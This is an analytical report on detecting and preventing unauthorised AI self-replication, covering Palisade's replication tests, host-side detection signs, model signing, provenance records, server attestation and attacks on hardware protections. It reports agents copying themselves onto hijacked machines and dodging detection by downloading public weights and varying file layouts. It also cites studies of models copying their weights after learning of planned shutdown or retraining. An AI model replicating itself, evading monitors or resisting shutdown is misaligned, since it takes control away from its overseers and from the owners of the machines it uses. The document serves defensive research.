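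Even a successful replicator would be slow on television boxes. Huxiu reports Anthropic's estimate that Gemma 4 would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference once on an unoptimised group of these boxes, and Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours. A replicator that gained control of 2 million boxes, about the size of a criminal network called Kimwolf, would have the computing power of roughly 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips common in data centres. Its main advantage would be that nobody could shut it down from one place.

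### What a machine's owner could notice

The agents in Palisade's tests installed vLLM, a free program that companies commonly use to serve open models. Palisade lists four possible signs of replication, all of which also occur in lawful work: a large file transfer, unusual GPU use, a new vLLM process and network scanning.

| Trace | Who could see it | When it is missing or looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
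| Network scanning | The network's owner | The agent already has an address, or a security team is running a test |
| Weights moving between two machines | Both owners and their hosts | The agent downloads public weights instead |
| Unused model files | The machine's owner | Engineers often keep old models |
| A new vLLM process | The machine's owner, but often not its cloud host | The machine already serves models |
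| A jump in GPU use | The owner and the cloud host | Training and other heavy jobs look similar |
| A simple device sending questions to a GPU machine | The network's owner | The device has a genuine AI feature |

Security experts expected the file transfer to give a replica away, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. This is a good argument about the largest models, but Palisade's bigger Qwen model took up only about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 16 minutes. Its smaller model took up less.

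In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that the weights were public and downloaded them to the second machine from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first, although nobody had suggested this. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. The first machine then sends out nothing unusual, and the second appears to be fetching a popular model from a popular site. A thief with unreleased weights couldn't do this.

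The agents also used several file-transfer tools and arranged each replica's files and start-up scripts differently, so a rule that matched one copy exactly might miss the next. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Palisade compares this with the median of ten days that companies took to detect an intrusion, as reported by the security firm Mandiant in 2024.

Infected machines that are too weak to run a model leave a different trace. CleverHans, a research group that studies machine learning security, built an AI-driven worm that runs its model on hijacked GPU machines and has weaker devices send their queries there. A security camera that keeps exchanging text with a GPU server is easier to recognise as a problem than the server alone, because few cameras have any reason to use a language model.

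Most of the other signs come from the set-up, so a host that inspects the machine a week later may find only a busy inference server running standard software. The lack of a deployment identity would still be detectable then, which is an advantage of enrolment over watching for suspicious activity. But this advantage depends on the agent being unable to obtain a credential. Palisade's agents normally had full administrative control of the machine before they installed a replica, and an intruder with that control could read any secret key stored in an ordinary file.

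### Genuine files, customers without a cloud host

When Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, it installed the same weights that its developer had published. Their digests would match the published ones and any signature on them would still verify, so checking open weights would mostly confirm that the copy was accurate. Checking the model files would help more if a thief had altered them, or if the weights were unreleased and the host somehow had their digests.

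Know-your-customer checks also fail here, because Palisade's agent took over machines that somebody else had already rented. The checks could hinder an agent that tried to rent a machine under a false name, but in this case the host has a real customer with a payment history, who is also the victim. The host would do best to tell the customer about the new server and ask whether it is theirs, as a bank does with an unexpected card payment.

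Nobody is in that position for a hijacked television box, which has no cloud host, an owner who rarely looks at it, and a manufacturer that may have stopped sending updates. Anthropic's recommended defences reflect this, and none of those that Wallstreetcn reports involves identifying servers. They include watching for household devices that suddenly move several gigabytes of data, and making devices harder to infect, for instance by banning weak default passwords, as Britain has done.

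The traffic signal looks weaker than the article suggests. With 4 gigabytes of memory per box, each box's share of a model would be smaller than many films, which these boxes are designed to download. An internet provider might do better to look for boxes that upload a lot or repeatedly exchange data with boxes in other homes. A provider would not have seen the traffic between Anthropic's 15 boxes, because they shared one local network, but few households own that many boxes.

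Making devices harder to compromise can shrink an outbreak even if most of them remain vulnerable. If each infected box infects 1.5 others on average, the number of infected boxes grows. Securing 40% of all boxes lowers that average to 0.9, so the number falls. Nobody has to tell a lawful inference server from a rogue one for this to work, but manufacturers do have to secure products that sell for $55.

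### Soft targets and orders to copy

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, his reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the programs, the programs were explicitly instructed to spread, and the researchers had deliberately left the target machines without a login. These points are correct, so the result does not demonstrate hacking. They do less to weaken the narrower finding that a model can get inference working on unfamiliar hardware, which is a separate step from gaining access to it.

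Palisade's agents broke into easy targets. The applications had no firewall or intrusion detection, and they stored the machine's login details where an intruder could reach them, which real applications rarely do. The prompt also named the target. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and are vulnerable enough to break into. Its study didn't test whether agents could find such machines. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's real systems two months later, so the easy targets are a poor reason to dismiss the break-in half of the experiment.

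The results show even less about whether an agent would copy itself without orders. Palisade told its agents to replicate, and several models often refused. The UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by December 2025, although models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Spontaneous copying can occur in particular circumstances. Pan and colleagues observed systems that learned of a planned shutdown while working on another task and copied themselves without explicit instructions. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents about being retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The motive makes little difference to the traces a host could find, since a replica ordered by a criminal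 and one an agent made for itself could use the same files and serving software.

Palisade's experiments also had no defender looking for the replicas or trying to remove them. So although a host could watch for the signs on Palisade's list, nobody has measured how often a detector based on them would miss a replica or flag a lawful customer. A cloud host could test this by letting researchers start replicas on a working cluster, among thousands of ordinary jobs, without telling the security team which ones they were.

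## Specifications and tests for signed model files and provenance records

Signing schemes mainly protect lawful users from tampered models. Signatures alone are poorly suited to catching unlawful users of genuine models, such as Palisade's Qwen replicas.

### How developers sign a model

OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) in June 2025. It sets a common format for signatures on AI models of any type and size. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

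1. The signing program computes a digest of each file in the model, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's secret key. One signature therefore covers the whole model.
4. The developer publishes the manifest and signature in a small separate file, the bundle, alongside the model's own files, which stay unchanged.
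5. Anyone who downloads the model checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests from the files on their own disk and compares the two sets. Verification passes only if they all match.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives two practical reasons for listing the digests file by file. A computer can hash several files at once, and when a website offers a model in several formats, a user who needs one format can check only those files. CoSAI recommends verifying a model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory, because the files could change in between. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) also calls for a check whenever somebody uses the model as the starting point for another one.

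The manifest inside the bundle is an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes an envelope that holds the manifest and its signature, and an outer layer that completes the bundle. The in-toto format accepts extra fields, so developers could later add other signed claims about the model.

### Login identities and long-held keys

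A signature is useful only to someone who knows whose key made it. Traditionally, a developer keeps one secret key for years and publishes the matching public key or a certificate for it. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign malicious models in the developer's name until somebody notices.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses logins so that signers don't have to keep long-term keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models. The developer, or the automated job that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to the login identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signing program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log.

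To verify the model later, a user specifies the identity and login provider they expect, and the program checks these against the certificate. The certificate will have expired by then, but the log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. A company can also monitor the log for signatures it didn't authorise, such as one made by an employee trying to release a model in its name.

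OMS accepts both methods. Computers on closed networks may be unable to reach Sigstore's public services, so their operators need long-held keys or a private Sigstore installation. A developer might also prefer not to announce an unreleased model in a public log. The log records when models are signed, not when servers start, so a rogue replica would leave no entry in it.

### A three-file model, altered and copied

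Suppose a developer releases a fictional model, Heron 2.1, as three files with a signed manifest. The manifest lists a digest beginning 7c1e for the weights, 02ab for the configuration and e95d for the tokenizer. In this example, only the weights change.

| What happens to the model | Digest of the weights | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| A customer downloads it | 7c1e… | Passes |
| Somebody changes one byte of the weights | b3f0… | Fails |
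| A user quantises the weights | 4d88… | Fails |
| An intruder copies the files and bundle to a hijacked server | 7c1e… | Passes |

A changed byte in a signed model file could be a disk error or part of a backdoor. The customer can't tell which from the digest, but knows not to use the file. Quantising compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen. It is common and usually lawful, but it also makes verification fail.

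Verification passes on the hijacked server because the files did come from the developer and nobody has altered them. **A signature proves a model's origin and integrity. It does not prove that anyone has permission to host it.**

Stronger cryptography would not change this. The verification program uses only the model's files, the bundle and the name of the expected signer. All three are the same on the hijacked server as on the customer's machine, so the program must give the same result on both.

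A thief can also delete the bundle, because the model runs without it. CoSAI lists intellectual property protection among the benefits of signing, on the grounds that company A can't pass off its own model as company B's if B signs everything it makes. That protects B's name, but A could still copy B's model, delete the bundle and sign the files as its own. B could then point to an earlier entry in the public log to show that it had the files first.

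Signatures are more useful once an investigator has found a suspicious machine. If the weights match a signed manifest, the investigator can tell which model is running and who made it without relying on the customer's description.

### Quantised copies

For the case in the third row of the table, CoSAI recommends that whoever quantises a model sign the new file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this new signature doesn't connect the file to the developer's model. The person who quantises a model usually isn't its developer, and could add a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. To confirm the connection, somebody else would have to quantise the signed original in the same way and get identical bytes.

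Liu and Tsai checked whether people could do this with the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Two had no usable weight file. None of the other 198 recorded enough information to repeat the process, although the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them. (Calibration data records which weights matter most, so that quantisation can preserve them more accurately.) All 198 lacked details of the build environment, such as the compiler settings of the quantisation program.

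The zero reflects incomplete documentation. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main four-bit files from the published descriptions. When they added two missing details, the compiler's rounding behaviour and the precision chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight target files on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting made the outputs agree across their test machines, with no statistically detectable loss of quality. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp, the main program for making these files, was still open in September 2026.

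An attacker can also hide edits among the small differences between legitimate copies of a model. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai estimated that about 2 million small, scattered edits could pass as ordinary variation between build environments. They also made targeted edits that changed the model's next word without triggering any of their statistical tests.

The same results suggest that a cloud host would struggle to recognise stolen models from a list of digests. One publisher offered a single small model in 23 quantised versions, each with its own digest. For three of the four quantisation types that Liu and Tsai compared, default builds on two kinds of processor produced different files. Even recomputing the calibration data from the same text changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in one model. A thief who quantised stolen weights with different calibration text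 would probably produce a file whose digest was not on any list. A developer that still had the original could compare the weights' numerical values instead, since quantisation changes most of them only slightly. However, it would first have to obtain the suspect file.

### Records of how a model was made

Provenance records describe a model's history, which a plain signature does not. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Every claim names the person or organisation making it, and users decide whom to believe. The signature lets users detect any later change to the claim, but the claim may still be false.

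CoSAI expects organisations to adopt these records in three stages. They first sign their models, then link each model's signature to the signatures of the data and other models it depends on, and finally publish structured records that software can check automatically. A company at the last stage could refuse any model whose record listed an untrusted dataset.

Provenance records for ordinary software usually use the format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). An SLSA build record lists what went into a program, the system that built it and the settings used. For a fine-tuned version of Heron, the record could include the original model's digest, the training data and the training script. Liu and Tsai note that SLSA records can include the calibration data and build settings that quantisation requires, but that nobody is required to include them.

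Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose collecting the records automatically while a model is being made. Their framework has seven requirements:

- verifiers can detect tampering with any artefact
- every change to a model produces a signed record
- verifiers can trace the model's full history, including steps that someone skipped or ran out of order
- the systems doing the work are strongly isolated
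- owners control who sees their data and models
- the framework works with any training set-up
- it adds little computing or storage cost

An Atlas program inside the cloud provider's training system hashes every input and output. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, which signs a record of the step with a key generated there. Each record includes the digest of the record before it, so a verifier can follow the chain back from the finished model to its data. The records go into a public log.

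Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype and used it to fine-tune BERT, an early language model, and a small model that ranks search results. The prototype added less than 8% to the training time. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the prototype's hardware evidence covered an ordinary processor. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that attestation for GPUs and other accelerators was still difficult, so we can infer little from the 8% figure about the overhead for a frontier model.

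Atlas guards against dishonest cloud providers, model makers and websites that distribute models, but it assumes the model's users can be trusted. That is reasonable for a system meant to protect those users. However, an unauthorised host is also a user, so Atlas does not guard against the people and agents that a scheme against rogue replication would have to catch.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an internet draft by one engineer, is the proposal that comes closest to covering servers. It describes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, an optional quantisation step, the deployment and every answer the model gives. The deployment record ties a model's digest to a public key for one deployment and to evidence from its hardware. The server signs each answer with the matching secret key. The signature also covers the time and can cover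 a digest of the prompt, so that nobody can attach an old answer to a new question.

A server running stolen weights could produce the same text as the lawful server but couldn't sign it with the lawful server's key. A customer who insisted on signed answers would notice, but this check would not expose a rogue agent that has no customers or a copy that runs only as an agent. Sharif lists weight theft among the threats, but nothing in the chain stops a thief from running the weights and ignoring the rest of the chain.

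The draft also proposes limits on how much quantisation may change the weights in each layer. Liu and Tsai think targeted edits like theirs would pass such a check. They add that a digest identifies the quantisation program but doesn't tell someone on a different kind of machine how to build an equivalent one.

These projects are at very different stages:

| Project | Latest known status |
|---|---|
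| OMS | Published specification with working software, in use at NVIDIA |
| Sigstore | Working public service that supports model signing |
| SLSA | Published specification for software, at version 1.2, with some early use for fine-tuned models |
| CoSAI's guidance | Approved in September 2025 as advice, not as a formal standard |
| Atlas | Research prototype |
| Sharif's draft | Individual proposal, revised in August 2026, which the internet standards body has not adopted |

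### Checking a model as its server starts

A signature offers no protection unless a program checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) examines where that check could happen in a working system. Kubernetes is software that starts and stops programs across a group of machines. KServe, a project Kliukovkin contributes to, is an add-on that uses Kubernetes to run inference servers.

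When KServe starts a new replica, it usually downloads the weights from online storage. Kubernetes can check a program's signature before starting it, but KServe downloads the weights after that check, and nothing verifies them. If someone has tampered with the stored files, the server will load them anyway.

Developers can avoid this by packaging the model as a container image, the same kind of package that Kubernetes uses for programs. The request to start the server can then include the image's digest, which the cluster can check before it starts the server. Current checking tools need some extra configuration to do this.

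Kliukovkin compared three ways of delivering a model on a single cloud machine, with the storage on the same machine to exclude network delays. The test files were the size of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. They contained random data plus a very small working model, so that each server could answer a request. Kliukovkin ran each test ten times, or five for the largest size. The times below are medians for the largest files, which totalled 140 gigabytes.

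| How the server gets the model | Can the cluster check it before starting? | First start | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image, attached directly | Yes | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Container image, in a helper program | Yes | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Download from online storage | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Container image, fetched by KServe's downloader | No | Not tested | Not tested |

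For the last two methods, Kliukovkin proposes that KServe's downloader check the files itself. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the time for the largest files. Reading the files again after the download to compute it added 53%, or about 20 minutes. The added time is therefore a poor reason to skip the digest check, as long as the software does it during the download. Kliukovkin didn't measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time shouldn't depend on the model's size.

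In strict mode, the proposed check would refuse to start the server after any error, including a missing signature, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature bundle. A second mode would only issue a warning, to give operators time to sign their existing models. The KServe project had accepted Kliukovkin's method of attaching images directly, but the integrity check was still a proposal when the study appeared.

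The check is designed to catch tampering in storage or over the network, and it relies on the cluster's own settings being trustworthy. Kliukovkin accepts that an attacker who can rewrite those settings defeats any check on the files. Palisade's agents had full control of their target machines, so they could have switched the check off or started vLLM without KServe. The proposal would protect an honest operator from a tampered model, but it would do almost nothing to stop someone dishonest from running an intact copy.

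The 12-second start also affects which signs of replication a machine's owner might notice, because an unapproved job could start another copy of a model already stored on the machine without any large file transfer. A real model would take longer to start than Kliukovkin's test model because the server must also load its weights onto the chips, but nothing would have to cross the network.

### Replacing a model with an older signed version

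Suppose Heron 2.0 is easy to trick into revealing customers' data, and the developer fixes the flaw in version 2.1. An attacker who controls the storage replaces the new files with the old ones and their original bundle. The developer did sign version 2.0, so a server that accepts anything the developer has signed will load it. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. The attacker could also substitute a different model signed by the same developer.

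Kliukovkin's remedy is for the operator to specify the model's name and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer. If the server's settings require Heron 2.1, version 2.0 fails the check even though its signature is valid. This works only if the developer signed the name and version along with the files, since otherwise the attacker could relabel the old files.

It also relies on the operator knowing which version is current. If the settings still specify version 2.0 because nobody has told the operator about 2.1, the flawed model will pass. Kliukovkin leaves this question open. Some software update systems address it by publishing a short-lived signed notice of the latest version, so that an operator who stops receiving notices knows something is wrong. The operator could instead specify an exact digest, which rules out any substitution but means changing the settings at every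 release.

A similar problem affects permission to host. If a developer withdraws Heron 2.0, its signature remains valid, because Sigstore's log is partly meant to let people verify old signatures. Developers would have to keep a separate record of any permission that can end.

### How many models carry a signature

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models for 2026. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reported in 2025 that Google was at the prototype stage.

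The best figures for Hugging Face are old and measure signatures on commits, which are individual changes to a repository, rather than on model files. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found about 1,240 signatures among 2.02 million commits to the Hugging Face models it examined from 2023, and only 296 were valid. Maven Central, a library of Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had them. Signing was optional in the study's other two libraries, which had signing rates of 1% or below.

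Ordinary programmers sign their work more often, but they rarely use newer methods. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion software commits, and only 0.02% of those signatures belonged to the family that includes Sigstore's. This is weak evidence about AI, because programmers sign commits for different reasons than companies sign models. The Maven figure is more useful because it suggests that most publishers will sign only when a distributor requires it.

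Until that happens, a missing signature gives a cloud host little reason for suspicion, just as a missing credential would if few servers were enrolled.

### A signed licence to host

A developer could sign a hosting licence stating, for example, that the server with a certain public key, operated by a named university, may run Heron 2.1 until 31 March 2027. None of the specifications above defines such a licence, but existing formats could probably carry one. CoSAI's third kind of claim, that a model has some property, is broad enough to include such a licence.

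The server would have to prove that it held the secret key matching the licence, since otherwise an intruder could copy the licence along with the model. The licence would therefore be only as reliable as the server's deployment identity. The licence would also need an expiry date or a way for the developer to cancel it.

An unauthorised copy of an open-weights model usually lacks the hardware owner's permission, which a developer's licence can't supply. Many open models have licences that let anyone run them, so their developers can't sensibly issue a list of approved servers. The hardware owner would have to sign permits for its own machines instead.

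Existing licence records would be an unreliable basis for provenance records. RedMonk (2026) reports that almost 70% of models on Hugging Face carry no licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models there named the model they were based on. Some of the rest were presumably trained from scratch, but a host that found a modified model would often have no easy way to learn whose permission it needed.

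Quantisation would complicate the licence further. If the licence named one exact digest, a lawful customer would need a new licence for each quantised version. If it allowed any version derived from Heron, the host would need proof of derivation, which Liu and Tsai found missing from all 198 repositories they examined.

Someone other than the server's operator, such as the cloud host or a developer that controls the decryption key, would also have to insist on seeing the licence. A thief with unencrypted weights and private hardware would not have to show it to either of them.

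The arrangement looks most practical for a developer that keeps its weights secret and lets a few cloud companies run them, because the developer knows its partners and could issue licences automatically. To catch unauthorised internal jobs as well, the developer would have to license each job instead of each machine, and its scheduling software would have to issue a new licence every time it started a replica.

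## Designs for proving the identity of a running server, and attacks on them

A hosting licence that names one server is useful only if the server can prove it is the one named. Large technology companies have long had a milder version of this problem, because their programs must identify one another across thousands of machines that start and stop all day. They solve it with workload identity, which gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking what the program is and where it runs.

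### Certificates for running programs

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is software that implements it. As SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains, an operator first registers each program with a central SPIRE server, listing its name and the properties it must have. The operator also installs a small helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's name for it is an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)

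The helper first proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it sends the SPIRE server an identity document that Amazon supplies to each virtual machine, and the server checks it with Amazon. On other hardware, the proof can be a key in a security chip or a single-use joining code. When a program later requests an identity, the helper looks up which process is calling, which user account it runs under and which part of the cluster it belongs to. If these details match a registered entry, the program receives its certificate.

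*SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives the example of a company's payments service. To get the payments certificate, a program must run on a machine in a particular security group, in the payments area of the cluster, under the payments account and from a specific container image. The certificate lasts an hour by default, so a thief who copies the secret key can impersonate the service only briefly. The helper fetches a new certificate before the old one expires.

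A developer could register its inference servers this way. An unapproved job on the same cluster would get no certificate if it used a different account or container image, so SPIRE is a practical starting point for catching internal unauthorised jobs. But anyone who can edit the register can approve their own job. The helper also relies on information from the operating system, which an intruder with full control of the machine, as Palisade's agents had, could falsify. SPIFFE also leaves out authorisation by design, as Vega notes, so other software has to decide what an identified program may do.

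### Evidence from the chips

Remote attestation reduces the reliance on the operating system by having the hardware vouch for it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. They divide the work into roles:

| Role | What it does | Who might fill it for an AI server |
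|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The inference server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the digests an approved server should have | The developer of the serving software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the approved digests and issues a result | The model's developer, a cloud company or an independent body |
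| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A service that holds decryption keys, or a customer |

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the result. In the passport model, the server gets it from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which sends it to the verifier. A certificate for an inference server follows the passport model, so customers don't have to contact the verifier every time they connect, but the result they rely on may be out of date.

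A machine starts collecting the evidence when it boots. Code in read-only memory computes a digest of the next program before running it, that program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The machine has to store or sign each digest so that later programs can't alter it, or a malicious program could erase its own digest.

On servers, the protected unit is usually a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others. Two common technologies, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected machines under Kubernetes, one signed digest covers the firmware, the operating system and the customer's program. Each AMD chip signs its own reports with a unique key, and *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*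 (2026) describes the chain of certificates that connects this key to AMD.

Language models run mostly on GPUs, so the verifier needs evidence about the GPU as well as the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a protected state, the hardware encrypts the link between it and the processor, and the verifier checks a report from each chip. The verifier also has to establish that both chips are in the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could combine a false report about the processor with a genuine one from somebody else's GPU.

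### One server, from start-up to first customer

Suppose the developer of Heron keeps a new model, Heron 3, secret and lets one cloud company host it. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with that company. The sequence below is invented, but it combines existing parts: SPIFFE-style certificates, the RATS roles, a public log like Sigstore's, and a key-release procedure from *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a report by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

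1. The cloud company starts a protected virtual machine with a GPU. The machine holds the serving program but no readable weights. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the secret one inside the machine.
2. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor and the GPU sign reports that include the number, so nobody can pass off yesterday's reports as new. The processor's report also covers the digest of the loaded software and the new public key.
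3. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the number is correct and that debugging features are off. It then looks for the software's digest on the approved list.
4. An issuer accepts the verifier's result and gives the server a certificate for its public key, valid for one hour. The certificate names the operator and the model.
5. The developer's key service also accepts the result. It encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the server's public key, so only the program inside the protected machine can use it. The program decrypts the weights, checks their digest against the developer's signed manifest and loads them.
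6. The issuer enters the certificate in a public log, where the developer can look for servers it never approved.
7. A customer's program connects and checks that the certificate is current, comes from a trusted issuer and appears in the log. It then challenges the server to prove that it holds the secret key.

If someone alters the serving program before it starts, the digest in step 2 changes, the verifier rejects it in step 3 and the server never obtains readable weights.

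The digest in step 2 usually won't cover the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loading program that works with many models, so its digest is the same whichever model it loads. The program therefore has to compute the weights' digest in step 5 and include it in another signed statement.

### What the signed statement should cover

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a paper on how operators can steer a model's answers without changing its weights, proposes a form for such a statement:

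R = Sign_K( H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t )

H computes a digest, θ is the model's weights, and C is the serving code. I is the inference policy, any rules the server applies to change the model's word choices while it is running. S is the sampler's settings, which control how the server picks each word from the model's probabilities, and t is the time. Sign_K is a signature with a key K that only the attested machine should hold.

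The policy needs its own digest because customers can't infer it from the answers. Suppose Heron recommends brand A half the time and brand B half the time. A rule that multiplies A's probability by 1.6 and B's by 0.4 makes the server recommend A 80% of the time. A different model that recommends A 80% of the time without any rule would give customers the same mix of answers. Camargo proves the general version of this result, but doesn't claim that any major provider secretly steers its answers. With the digests in R, an auditor could tell the two servers apart without the operator publishing its policy.

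R contains no information about the operator or its permission to host the model. A thief with decrypted weights and suitable chips could load them into a protected machine and produce an accurate R. To serve as evidence of authorisation, R would also need to include the server's public key and the digest of a hosting licence. Elsewhere in the paper, Camargo suggests a longer list that adds the model's hidden instructions and the documents it can search, since these also change its answers.

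### Testing the sequence against four kinds of theft

The sequence protects Heron 3 best while the weights are in storage. A thief who copies the encrypted file has no key, and the key service will refuse any machine that fails step 3. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the thief could keep the file until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. The thief could also start an old version of the serving program with a known flaw. The hardware would report the old version accurately, and the key service would release the key if the developer had forgotten to remove that version from the approved list. The thief could then use the flaw to read the weights.

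If someone copies the weights after step 5, the key service can no longer stop them by withholding the key, and they can load the weights on an ordinary machine without contacting the verifier.

A stolen certificate is useless without its secret key, but an intruder who obtains both can pose as the lawful server until the one-hour certificate expires. Renewal requires new evidence from the original hardware, which the intruder can't produce on another machine. The stolen credential wouldn't unlock the weights either, because the key service also requires new evidence. The immediate danger is to customers, who might send private data to the wrong server, and to cloud hosts that exempt credentialed servers from further checks. The public log wouldn't help much, because it would contain one valid entry for the certificate no matter how many machines were using it.

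Openly released weights need no decryption key, so an agent that starts GLM-5.2 on a university's hijacked server can skip the whole sequence. If the server's chips support attestation, the agent could even get accurate evidence that its copy is unmodified. To expose the job, the university would have to run its own certificate issuer and certify only the jobs on its register.

### Why a model's name doesn't identify its configuration

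A simpler scheme, in which each server declares the name of its model, wouldn't be enough. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that a hosted model's name directs requests to a service, and that the provider can change the service's weights, instructions, filters or hardware without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the name stayed the same throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had.

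Ristea and Mavroudis call a model name stable over a given period or group of users if it always leads to the same configuration. They tested six OpenAI model names using the system fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI returned with some answers to identify the configuration that produced them. From March to May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account and collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each name.

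None of the names was stable, not even the dated versions that researchers treat as fixed. The steadiest, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes. The general name GPT-4.1 returned 223, and the most common appeared in only 7.2% of responses.

OpenAI hasn't published the code's precise meaning, and a change of hardware or serving software might be enough to produce a new one, so the figures don't mean that OpenAI changed GPT-4.1's weights 223 times. But they do suggest that a verifier's approved list could be hard to maintain. If each code stood for a separately measured configuration, the verifier would have needed more than 200 approved digests for one model name within two months, and would have had to remove each one promptly when the provider retired it. A provider could shorten the list by measuring only the small part of the system that handles the weights.

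### Systems in use and under development

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, comes closest to the full sequence. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers with approved software can read it. Apple publishes digests of that software in a public log and lets outside researchers inspect the software. Because Apple designs the phones, the servers and their main chips, it can set this up without negotiating with other companies. The system lets phones avoid unapproved servers but does not find those servers.

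Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published alongside the report with Pattern Labs, describes a design that keeps the approved list short. Most of the inference server sits outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small loader in its own virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes work to the AI chips. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, which ensures several engineers have reviewed them. A key server releases the decryption keys only to a loader that has proved which software it is running.

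A smaller protected area means that the evidence covers less of the system. Hidden instructions or filters outside the loader could change without affecting its digest. Anthropic has considered making the loader run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use. This would do more than identity checks to prevent a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense, because a job that skipped the classifier couldn't use the weights. Anthropic described the project as early research and planned to rely on cloud companies for physical security.

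Cloud companies already sell many of the parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list confidential computing services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and note that some cloud key management services can restrict decryption to attested machines. The AI developer Cohere runs inference in protected virtual machines in its Model Vault Encrypted product. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the verifier is Intel Trust Authority, a service run by the chip maker. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes packaging a model as an encrypted container image that is unusable until it reaches an attested machine.

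NVIDIA has a similar design for companies that want to run secret models on other people's hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design should stop the host's administrators from reading the weights or keys. It doesn't protect against flaws in the serving program, a compromised administrator of the key service, or physical attack.

### How researchers have broken the hardware protections

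The exclusion of physical attacks became more important in October 2025, when Chuang, Seto and colleagues first disclosed the cheap attack described in *TEE.fail* (2026). For less than $1,000, they built a device, mostly from second-hand parts, that records the encrypted data passing between a processor and its memory. Because the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, they could use patterns in the recordings to recover the secret key behind Intel's attestation. They did this on a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date.

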